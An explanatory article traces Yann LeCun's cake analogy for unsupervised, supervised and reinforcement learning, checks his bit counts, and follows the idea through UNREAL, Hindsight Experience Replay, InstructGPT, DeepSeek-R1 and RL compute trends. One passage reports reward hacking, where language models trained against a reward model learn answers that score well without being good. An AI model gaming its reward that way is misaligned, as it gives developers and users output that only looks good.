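# Yann LeCun's cake analogy for machine learning

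## What LeCun claimed in 2016 and how he counted the bits

The cake analogy comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs improve by adjusting themselves to data. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who then also directed Facebook's AI research laboratory (FAIR), made it well known in 2016. It compares intelligence to a cake, in which unsupervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning (RL) is the cherry on top. The order follows LeCun's estimates of how much information the machine has to predict per training example in each kind of learning.

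Unsupervised learning means learning from data that no person has labelled. An infant who watches spoons and toys drop to the floor comes to expect the next one to fall without being told that it will. LeCun mostly meant one form of unsupervised learning, in which the machine predicts something it has not yet seen, such as the next frames of a video, and then compares its prediction with the actual data. He also called this predictive learning, and from about 2018 self-supervised learning. In supervised learning, the machine learns to reproduce labels or answers that people supply, as a child does when a parent points at a picture and says "cow". In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well they went. A child learning to ride a bicycle learns partly in this way, from falling and from staying upright.

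LeCun measured the information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so identifying one of eight takes three bits, the answers to three questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. When one answer is much more likely than the other, the likely answer gives less information, and the average falls below one bit.

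### From a lecture in Paris to a keynote in Barcelona

LeCun held this view before he used the cake analogy. In a Reddit AMA in May 2014, he wrote that "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning" (FastML, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*). He granted in the same answer that deep learning's recent practical successes with images and speech had all come from purely supervised training.

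LeCun was using the cake analogy by 4 February 2016, when he showed its three parts on screen with a bit count beside each in *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France. About five weeks later AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A post on the technology site Slashdot concluded that "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI". Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* reported that LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong" and answered with the cake, introducing it with "As I've said in previous statements". He wrote that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, "but we don't know how to ...", and that this was only the obstacle they knew about.

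LeCun spoke to his largest audience that year in December, when he gave a keynote titled "Predictive Learning" at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Barcelona. Hendrich (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Highlights*, counted about 6,000 participants at the conference. In the abstract, NeurIPS's *Predictive Learning*, LeCun observed that nearly all working systems relied on labels from people, and that these systems lacked the common sense humans and animals pick up by observing the world and acting in it. He wrote that machines would have to learn predictive models of the world from raw images, video and text, and that the main difficulty was that the world is only partly predictable.

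*Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (Peng, 2019) describes the cake as one of the most popular memes in the AI community. People usually quote it as a single sentence beginning "If intelligence is a cake", but that sentence isn't in LeCun's slides. The slides contain a question about information and three headings with a number under each, and people can easily leave out the numbers when they repeat the analogy.

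### Checking the figures

On the February 2016 slide, LeCun put the amount of information the machine needs to predict at "a few bits for some samples" for RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample for supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample for unsupervised learning. He repeated these figures in January 2017, the month after the keynote, in the slides for *A Path to AI*, a talk on how machines could become intelligent and beneficial. He used them again in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019), a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He did not show how he had arrived at the figures, but they are orders of magnitude, and simple cases reproduce them.

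In RL, a reward that records only a win or a loss carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the player wins half the time. A beginner who wins one game in a hundred gets about 0.08 bits per game on average, since nearly every result is the expected defeat. A reward with eight equally likely levels would carry three bits. The phrase "for some samples" matters as much as "a few bits" because a game of 200 moves may give a reward only once, at the end.

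The standard example of supervised learning in 2016 was ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, the bottom of LeCun's range. More detailed labels carry more bits. Some datasets assign one of about 30 categories to every pixel, which takes just under five bits per pixel, so about 2,000 independently labelled pixels would reach the top of the range. A fully labelled picture of 256 by 256 pixels would nominally take about 320,000 bits, far above the range, but most of those bits are redundant because neighbouring pixels nearly always belong to the same object.

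The same discount applies to the cake. A raw colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value, holds

$$256 \times 256 \times 3 \times 8 = 1{,}572{,}864 \text{ bits},$$

and a machine that predicts several frames is soon in the millions. But this is the size of the file before anyone removes the redundancy. An ordinary JPEG of such a picture might take 10 to 20 kilobytes, roughly 100,000 bits, and in a video most of the next frame repeats the last one. Suppose that only one raw bit in a hundred is news. The frame then still carries about 16,000 bits, well over a thousand times as much as an ImageNet label, though no longer much more than the richest labels in LeCun's own range. So the ranking survives a severe discount for the usual kinds of label, and the gap between cake and icing shrinks a good deal.

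Some of the remaining bits are of no use to a learner. In a 2018 talk (LeCun (2018), in *IJCAI-ECAI 2018, Yann LeCun Learning World Models*), LeCun gave the example of a pen that someone stands on a table and lets go. A machine can learn that the pen will fall but not in which direction, and the bits that record the direction contain nothing it could apply to the next pen. A program that has to make a single prediction, and is penalized for its squared error, averages all the possible futures and produces a blur. Other bits, such as those that record the pattern of the tablecloth, are perfectly predictable and of little interest. In his January 2017 slides, LeCun added a warning under his largest number, the millions of bits: "But these are unreliable bits!"

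### Why more bits should allow a bigger machine

The bit counts matter because, according to the same LeCun slides, the number of samples a large learning machine needs depends on how much information it is asked to predict, and "the more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be". Size here means the number of parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A network with many parameters and little information to determine them can fit its training examples in countless ways, most of which will fail on new examples. In his Paris lecture, LeCun concluded that only unsupervised learning could provide enough information for networks with billions of parameters, because supervised learning would require too much labelling and RL too many trials.

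LeCun gave no exchange rate between bits and parameters. The crudest possible one is a bit for each parameter, and it shows how the argument runs for a network with a billion of them:

| Kind of learning | LeCun's figure per sample | Example | Bits in the example | Samples needed for a billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A few bits, for some samples | A win or a loss | At most 1 | At least 1 billion games |
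| Supervised learning | 10 to 10,000 bits | One of 1,000 categories | About 10 | About 100 million labelled images |
| Unsupervised learning | Millions of bits | One raw colour frame, 256 by 256 pixels | About 1.6 million | About 640 frames |

A hundred million labelled images is more than 80 ImageNets, which supports LeCun's point about labelling effort. But the 640 frames in the bottom row are less than half a minute of film, and nobody would expect them to train a network of that size to understand anything, so the raw bit count greatly overstates how much a network can learn from the cake.

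The premise has a longer history than the slide. LeCun took it from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, and quoted an answer that Hinton had given on Reddit in 2014. The brain, Hinton wrote there, has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells that learning strengthens or weakens, while a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds. "So we have a lot more parameters than data." Dividing the one by the other gives

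$$\frac{10^{14} \text{ synapses}}{10^{9} \text{ seconds}} = 10^{5} \text{ synapses per second of life.}$$

For experience to set all of the brain's synapses, it has to supply about 100,000 constraints every second. Hinton thought these could come only from the senses, including the body's sense of its own position, so he concluded that the brain must do a great deal of unsupervised learning. According to LeCun, Hinton had been saying this since the late 1970s. Rocki (2015) used the same calculation in *Thinking Required*, two months before the Paris lecture, to argue that labels alone could not hold enough information.

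As arithmetic this holds up well. A billion seconds is about 32 years. LeCun's own Paris slides put the number of synapses nearer $10^{15}$, which raises the requirement to a million constraints per second, and a single raw frame of the kind counted above would still cover it. Labels come nowhere near. A person who heard a new ten-bit label every second from birth, asleep and awake, would collect $10^{10}$ bits in that time, one for every 10,000 of Hinton's synapses. (Hinton counted "dimensions of constraint" rather than bits, and one dimension, such as the brightness at one point, can carry several bits or almost none. The gap is wide enough for this not to matter.)

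The weak step is the assumption that each parameter needs its own constraint. ImageNet's labels add up to about 12 million bits, but in the same Paris lecture LeCun described successful object-recognition networks with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Hinton gave a more extreme example in an interview with AIhub. He repeated the calculation with eye movements, comparing perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime with 100 trillion synapses. He then applied the same ratio to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which gave a network of about half a billion parameters. "And if you train a network like that, it works," he said, because the network soon makes no errors on its training data and stops learning. MNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so its labels hold about 200,000 bits, or one for every 2,500 parameters.

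The brain also need not start blank. Evolution may have fixed part of the wiring, and synapses that are roughly set from the start need less from experience. LeCun left the question open. In a November 2017 lecture, he asked how much prior structure animal learning requires and called this the old debate about nature and nurture, according to Vodrahalli's notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (2017).

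Hinton's argument is best read as a reason to expect that a large learner will get most of its information from unlabelled data, if it needs that much information at all. It does not prove that a large network cannot learn from labels. LeCun's premise that a machine can usefully be larger the more it has to predict holds as a general tendency, but the amount a machine has to predict does not set a strict limit on its useful size.

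### What LeCun did not say about reinforcement learning

LeCun's February 2016 slide labeled the cherry "Reinforcement Learning" without qualification, which made it easy to read as an insult to RL, and many readers took it that way. By January 2017 the heading was "Pure Reinforcement Learning", which narrowed the claim to what LeCun calls pure RL, where a machine learns only from the reward. Pure RL is usually model-free, meaning that the machine has no internal model of what its actions will bring about, so it has to try them. This is harmless in a video game, which a computer can run thousands of times and faster than real time. LeCun said in 2018 that a car learning to drive this way would have to run off a cliff a few thousand times before it learned not to.

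His remedy was to keep RL but base it on a predictive model. The keynote abstract calls predictive models "a necessary component of model-based planning and reinforcement learning", meaning RL in which the machine tries actions in its model before trying them in the world. According to Vodrahalli's notes, when someone at the 2017 lecture asked whether predictive models could improve RL, LeCun replied that model-based methods were harder to apply than model-free ones and that planning cannot remove the error left by an inaccurate model.

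In the January 2017 slides, the cake is followed by a slide headed "Not a jab at RL (we do RL at FAIR)". It lists the laboratory's win in a 2016 competition for programs that play the shooting game Doom, and its software for training programs on the strategy game StarCraft. By 2018 LeCun was calling the cake slide "completely obnoxious" and pointing out that it showed a Black Forest cake, on which the cherry is "not optional".

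### Four claims in one picture

People who argue about the cake analogy are often arguing about different questions. The slide's numbers bear directly on only one of them, which is how much feedback each method gives a machine per sample. LeCun's ranking of the methods by that measure is right for ordinary cases, with the discounts described above.

A method can supply very little feedback and still take a vast amount of computing, so the bit counts don't show which method takes the most computing. LeCun's 2019 slides include the example of ELF OpenGo, a Go program from his own laboratory that learned from 20 million games against itself on 2,000 graphics processors over 14 days. The program had to play out every game to get a win or loss. If that result is the only feedback counted, it received at most 20 million bits of reward, about as many as 13 raw frames of video contain.

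The same example is a reason not to treat the number of bits as a measure of ability. Nobody learns to play Go from thirteen frames of video. How useful a bit is depends on what it is about, and a bit that separates winning play from losing play is very useful to a Go player. LeCun believed that people and animals learn most of what they know by observation, but he had other reasons for thinking so. He pointed to experiments in which babies see a toy cart pushed off a platform and the cart appears to float in the air. Babies under six months take no notice, while babies of about ten months stare in surprise. Between those ages they have learned something about gravity, when they can do little except watch. This is good evidence that watching teaches basic physics, but it doesn't show how much of an adult's competence comes from watching.

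The point of LeCun's March 2016 post was to advise researchers to work on unsupervised learning, because nobody knew how to do it well or, as he put it in Paris, "even formulate it". Piekniewski (2016) recounts in *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments* that LeCun, speaking at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2016, described unsupervised learning as the hill in front of the field, with perhaps more hills behind it that no one could see yet. Such advice depends on the state of the art. It could be right in 2016 and out of date once someone found a way to do unsupervised learning well, even if the number of bits in a frame of video stayed the same.

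## The "many cherries" reply and the change to "self-supervised", 2016 to 2021

Some RL researchers answered LeCun with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. According to Peng, researchers at DeepMind made it in response to LeCun's first slide, to argue that RL can draw on many reward signals and so deserves more than a single cherry. Peng doesn't name them or date the picture. It existed by 6 December 2017, when Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning at the University of California, Berkeley, showed it in a keynote at NIPS and joked that he preferred a cake with a lot of cherries. Others have credited the picture to Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 paper from OpenAI, probably because Abbeel co-wrote the paper and used its method to explain the picture. Abel (2017), who took notes during the talk, recorded Abbeel's claim that the method "is exactly this cherry cake".

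In Packt Hub's account of the keynote, Abbeel granted that reward alone gives little signal, and he pointed out that people with 15 minutes of practice at a video game tended to beat a program trained for 115 hours. LeCun made the same complaint in *Deep Learning* (2018), his slides for a talk at Cargèse in Corsica, noting that the best RL method needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to match typical human performance on 57 Atari games. As a remedy, LeCun wanted machines to predict what they would observe, while Abbeel wanted to turn more of a machine's experience into rewards.

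### Four hundred extra rewards

DeepMind had already built UNREAL, an agent (a program that chooses actions) with many rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes it. DeepMind's post about UNREAL (Jaderberg, Mnih and Czarnecki, 2016, *Reinforcement learning with unsupervised auxiliary tasks*) is dated 17 November 2016, a few weeks before LeCun's keynote, so the agent was not a reply to that talk.

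The researchers started from A3C, a standard model-free algorithm in which many copies of an agent play in parallel, and gave its neural network extra tasks to learn alongside the game. In one task, called pixel control, they divided the middle of the screen into a 20 by 20 grid of cells. At each step, every cell yields an artificial reward equal to the average change in its pixels since the previous frame, and the network learns which actions would change each cell most. The agent doesn't choose its moves in the game this way, but learning pixel control still helps because both tasks use the same layers of the network to process the screen.

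Jaderberg and colleagues used the example of a baby who wants to see as much red as possible to explain why control might teach more than prediction. The baby has to learn that it can pull a red toy closer, crawl towards it, or cry until a parent fetches it. It would not need to learn any of this if it only had to reproduce the red already in view.

The other main task was reward prediction. The network predicts from three consecutive frames whether the next one will bring a positive reward, a negative reward or none. Since rewards are rare, the researchers drew half of the examples from moments just before one. If a reward arrives on one step in a hundred, learning whether it arrives gives about 0.08 bits per step, as with the beginner who wins one game in a hundred. In the balanced sample, it gives a full bit. The network gets much more practice at recognizing what leads up to rewards,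 although the sample adds no new information because it repeats the same few rewards. The researchers also had the agent replay recent experience to improve its estimates of future reward.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on Labyrinth, a set of 13 three-dimensional levels in which the agent collects fruit, finds its way through mazes or plays laser tag. UNREAL's average score was 87% of an expert human's, compared with 54% for A3C, and its median was 92%, compared with 45%. They wrote that the average had more than doubled, but only the median had. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score with about a tenth of the experience. On 57 Atari games, it averaged 880% of human performance, but a few games with very high scores pulled that average up, and the median was 250%.

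In a comparison that bears directly on LeCun's proposal, Jaderberg and colleagues replaced pixel control on three maze levels with reconstruction of the screen image, which contains far more bits. The agent learned faster at first but ended with worse scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control the changes worked best. The researchers suspected that reconstruction trained the network on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that bring rewards are seldom in view. The test was small, but the result is what one would expect if many of the bits in an image are useless to the learner.

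### Learning from a miss

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces its method with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard RL algorithm learns only that the shot failed. A person can also learn that the same shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) lets a program learn this too.

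One of their tasks was for a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target on a table. After each step the arm receives the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |x - g| \le \varepsilon \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the position of the box, $g$ is the target and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed tolerance. Training then goes as follows.

1. The program picks a target $g$ at random and gives it to the neural network together with the positions of the gripper and the box.
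2. The arm pushes, and the box stops in the wrong place, $g'$. Every step has earned −1, so nothing in the rewards separates a good push from a bad one. The program stores each step with its action, its reward and the target.
3. The program stores the same steps again, but writes $g'$ where the target was and recalculates the rewards. The box did reach $g'$, so the failed attempt at one target has become a successful attempt at another.
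4. The network trains on a random mixture of the original and rewritten steps. The algorithm has to be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions the arm chose while pursuing some other aim. The rewriting is legitimate because the target affects what the arm does but not how the box moves.

Because the target is one of the network's inputs, what the network learns about reaching $g'$ helps it reach nearby targets. The targets also get harder automatically, since an untrained arm leaves the box in places that are easy to reach and leaves it in harder ones as it improves.

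Andrychowicz and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a puzzle in which a program flips switches one at a time until they match a random pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion settings, so a program that learns only from success would practically never succeed and have something to learn from. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 switches by itself and with 50 when the researchers added HER.

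They then tried three tasks with the simulated arm: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. DDPG, the standard algorithm they used for continuous movement, solved none of the three. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, and it did the same for sliding once the researchers rewrote each step with several positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. To make lifting easier to learn, they started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. When they moved the lifting program to a real robot, it succeeded in two trials out of five. Its training had not included errors in the measured position of the box, and after they retrained it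 with errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five.

The researchers also tried a reward based on the box's distance from the target, which contains more bits than a yes or no. Yet neither plain DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any of the tasks with it. One reason they gave was that such a reward penalizes clumsy early pushes, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

### Where the extra information comes from

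The reply succeeds as a defence of RL algorithms. An agent trained by RL does not have to wait for one rare reward, and both teams got large improvements without human labels. But neither team got more information from the task's own reward. The place where the box stopped is an observation that the program already had and that plain RL does not use. Pixel control's 400 rewards per step are also computed from observations, as averages over 19,200 colour values on the screen. In LeCun's analogy, the extra rewards therefore come from the cake, where he had said most of the information lay.

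These experiments give less support to LeCun's advice to predict raw images. UNREAL improved most when the agent learned what its actions could change, which a machine can't easily learn from video alone, and reconstructing the whole image hurt performance. LeCun and Abbeel also disagreed less than their cake pictures suggest. LeCun wanted RL with a predictive model, and Abbeel recommended such methods too. In *Reducing Data Needs for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, an abstract for a workshop at the same conference, Abbeel listed HER first and recent model-based methods second. He said the model-based methods needed a hundredth as much experience as model-free ones.

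A NeurIPS reviewer saw another limit to HER. The reviewer liked the idea but worried, in comments published under the title *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), that it would rarely apply "without a tremendous amount of task insight". HER suits pushing a box on a table because every resting place is a possible target and neighbouring targets call for similar pushes. In Go, treating a loss as the goal teaches a player much less about how to win. HER also doesn't remove LeCun's objection about learning in the real world. The training schedule for the arm came to 160,000 simulated attempts, and relabelling a real car's crash as a success would not undo the damage.

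### A new name for the cake

Jaderberg and colleagues captioned their comparison of reconstruction, prediction and control "various forms of self-supervised learning". By August 2018 LeCun was using the same term for the cake. His Cargèse slides use "Self-Supervised Learning (cake génoise)" in place of "unsupervised" (génoise is a kind of sponge cake). The change became widely known in February 2019, when LeCun gave a plenary talk at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco and Peng reported the new term as an update to the recipe.

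LeCun thought "unsupervised" described the method wrongly. At a conference in 2020 he said he preferred "self-supervised" because the algorithms "are really akin to supervised learning", according to TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020). In an example from his conference paper *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), the first four frames of a six-frame video can be the question and the last two the answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, as it does from labelled photographs, but nobody has to write the answers. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and Ishan Misra called "unsupervised" an "ill-defined and misleading term" because it suggests that the network gets no supervision, when it gets more feedback than in the other kinds of learning.

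The new name is also narrower. Unsupervised learning includes methods such as sorting data into clusters, in which the machine has no hidden answer to predict, and LeCun's bit counts had never fitted those methods. The slides of August 2018 and those LeCun showed in Princeton in October 2019 have the same three bit counts as in 2016, without the January 2017 warning that the millions of bits were unreliable.

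### Text worked and video did not

LeCun told the ISSCC audience that self-supervised learning did not yet work very well for signals such as video. In his October 2019 slides he wrote "works great!" beside text and "works so-so" beside images, and he described video prediction as far from a complete solution. His slides had always used future video frames as the example of the cake, although self-supervised learning was working better for text.

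He and Misra explained the difference by how a machine represents uncertainty. A network completing "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna" can't determine whether the first word is "lion" or "cheetah", but it can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, with high values for a few predators and low values for everything else. No such list is possible for the next frame of a video, because the number of plausible frames is infinite. A network that has to predict a single frame produces the blurred average that LeCun had described in 2018. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said that the word method has a flaw too. The network scores each blank separately, so its probabilities can't reflect that lions hunt larger prey than cheetahs do. He thought this mattered little in practice.

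The success with text fits the bit counts poorly. In the interview LeCun put the vocabulary at perhaps 100,000 words, so one missing word is worth at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. Meta AI says a typical training text has about 1,000 words, and LeCun says the program removes about a tenth of them. That makes roughly 1,700 bits per text at most, and fewer in practice because many of the missing words are predictable from context. This is far below millions and within the range of 10 to 10,000 bits that LeCun gave for supervised learning. Text's advantage over labelled photographs was that nobody had to label it, so a network could train on as much of it as anyone could collect.

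Progress with images came partly from methods that don't try to predict the images themselves. LeCun and Misra reported on SEER, a network that Facebook trained on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet's labels. After this training, it classified 84.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. SEER learns to give matching descriptions to altered versions of the same picture rather than to fill in missing pixels, so it doesn't have to predict most of the bits in the picture.

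LeCun still kept the argument from information. In the 2021 article he and Misra restated it without giving numbers. In the podcast interview he went through the count again, still using a video clip as his example of self-supervised learning. A few minutes later he said that training from video "has not been successful yet".

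## Language models trained in the cake's order, 2022 to 2026

Self-supervised learning had succeeded with text, and by 2022 OpenAI was training language models in the order of LeCun's cake. The first stage is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because both patterns appear on web pages. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers written by people. In the third, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. In *Lecture 5* of his course on the later stages, Nathan Lambert matches the three stages to the cake, icing and cherry and concludes that "the analogy is complete".

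### A small model that people preferred to a large one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
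2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an RL algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The layers are less separate here than on LeCun's slide. The first two steps are supervised learning from people's judgements, and the third involved no new labelling. The researchers also mixed next-token prediction into the third step, because RL alone made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation.

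Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the RL stage took 60. The RL stage, the cherry in LeCun's analogy, therefore used 1.6% as much computing as pretraining, but already 12 times as much as the supervised stage, the icing.

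The contractors preferred the large InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. These preferences measure how well a model does what OpenAI's customers ask, and tuning did not give the small model GPT-3's knowledge. The large InstructGPT also still made obvious mistakes. When the researchers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories.

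### Reinforcement learning without the icing

Developers could not simply run RLHF for longer, because a model trained for long against a reward model finds answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek encountered this problem in its own training, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of one RL stage.

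For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek used RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. If the question asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the program checks whether the answer is 77. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied RL directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

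At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The algorithm, GRPO, compared the attempts at the same question by giving attempt $i$ the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose that four attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each right attempt then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

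On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Some accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The model's answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try alternatives, and the word "wait" became common in them late in training.

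V3's pretraining text runs to July 2024, months after the examination, so the base model could have seen the problems. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with its tests, but acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases. The gain is unlikely to be just recall, because the base model had already trained on the same text and scored 15.6% before RL. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, also scored 78.8% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after that cutoff, compared with 43.2% for the ordinary V3 assistant.

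Training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining the base model at 2,664,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, or $5.3 million. Reinforcement learning therefore cost 3.8% as much as pretraining and multiplied the AIME score by five.

DeepSeek brought back supervised learning, the icing in LeCun's analogy, for R1 because R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. It trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then with RL, then on about 800,000 supervised samples, then with RL again. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero. The supervised stage was barely needed for this kind of mathematics, but DeepSeek still wanted it for readable prose and for tasks whose answers no program can check.

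### How large the cherry has become

Checkable rewards made longer RL runs worthwhile. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax used about 258,000 GPU-hours on RL for its M1 model in 2025, two and a half times as many as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that RL with verifiable rewards had "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Karpathy thought most of that year's progress had come from longer RL on models of about the same size.

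*Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, disclosed using more compute on RL for Composer 1.5 than on pretraining its base model. Digital Applied concludes that this is now generally true at the leading laboratories, but one specialized coding model is weak evidence for that. Composer 1.5 reused its predecessor's base model with 20 times as much RL, and the balance could be very different at a laboratory that keeps pretraining larger base models.

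Other evidence indicates that RL has grown, but not what share of training it makes up. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in February that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large laboratories, now works mostly on RL. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to bring "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps. With gains of that kind, a laboratory has to multiply the amount of RL training by a constant factor for each further improvement of the same size. In a November talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources that the later stages of training demand with those that pretraining demanded at the start of 2023.

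These budgets are also hard to compare because RL spends much of its computing on generating attempts rather than adjusting the network. For Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, generating attempts took 5 to 14 times as much computing as training, and the training chips sat idle about three-quarters of the time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that data on the growth of RL are thin and that RL has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. RL's rising share of computing is therefore an uncertain measure of how much learning happens in RL.

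Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into one index. It reports that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this RL training. RL doesn't explain the whole difference, since reasoning models also use more computing each time they answer and base models kept improving. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, describes a clearer case, in which the base model stayed the same. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from the later stages of training alone.

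### New abilities or old ones

If RL mostly makes a model use what it learned in pretraining, then a large RL budget is compatible with LeCun's picture, because the cherry would be expensive and the cake would still hold the substance. Researchers have tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. With a pass rate of $p$ and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

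$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, while an RL model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the RL model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, for an average above 99%, while the RL model reaches only 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in several families of models, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when both were given many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the RL models used. The researchers concluded that RL narrows a model's behaviour towards answers that work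 and does not extend what it can solve.

Lucky guesses may explain part of the result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,000 random guesses would have about a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once. But guessing hardly helps with programming problems, where the base models also overtook the RL models. A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as an ability. A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts can produce the proof, but it is too unreliable to use. RL that raises the rate to one in two makes the model useful, whether or not the ability counts as new.

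Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) that the earlier RL runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base, in this case by ordering the training problems in a curriculum. Lambert still lists this as an open question.

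Where good demonstrations exist, they can improve a model much more than RL does. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) generated 1,877 puzzles in which a model has to diagnose why another AI model's training failed, with a program awarding partial credit. On the harder puzzles, a small model with 3 billion parameters earned 31% of the available credit at first and 83% after training on 1,200 worked answers. RL then added 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, and 0.3 points on a separate set of unfamiliar puzzles. Without the worked answers, RL added less than two points on the harder puzzles.

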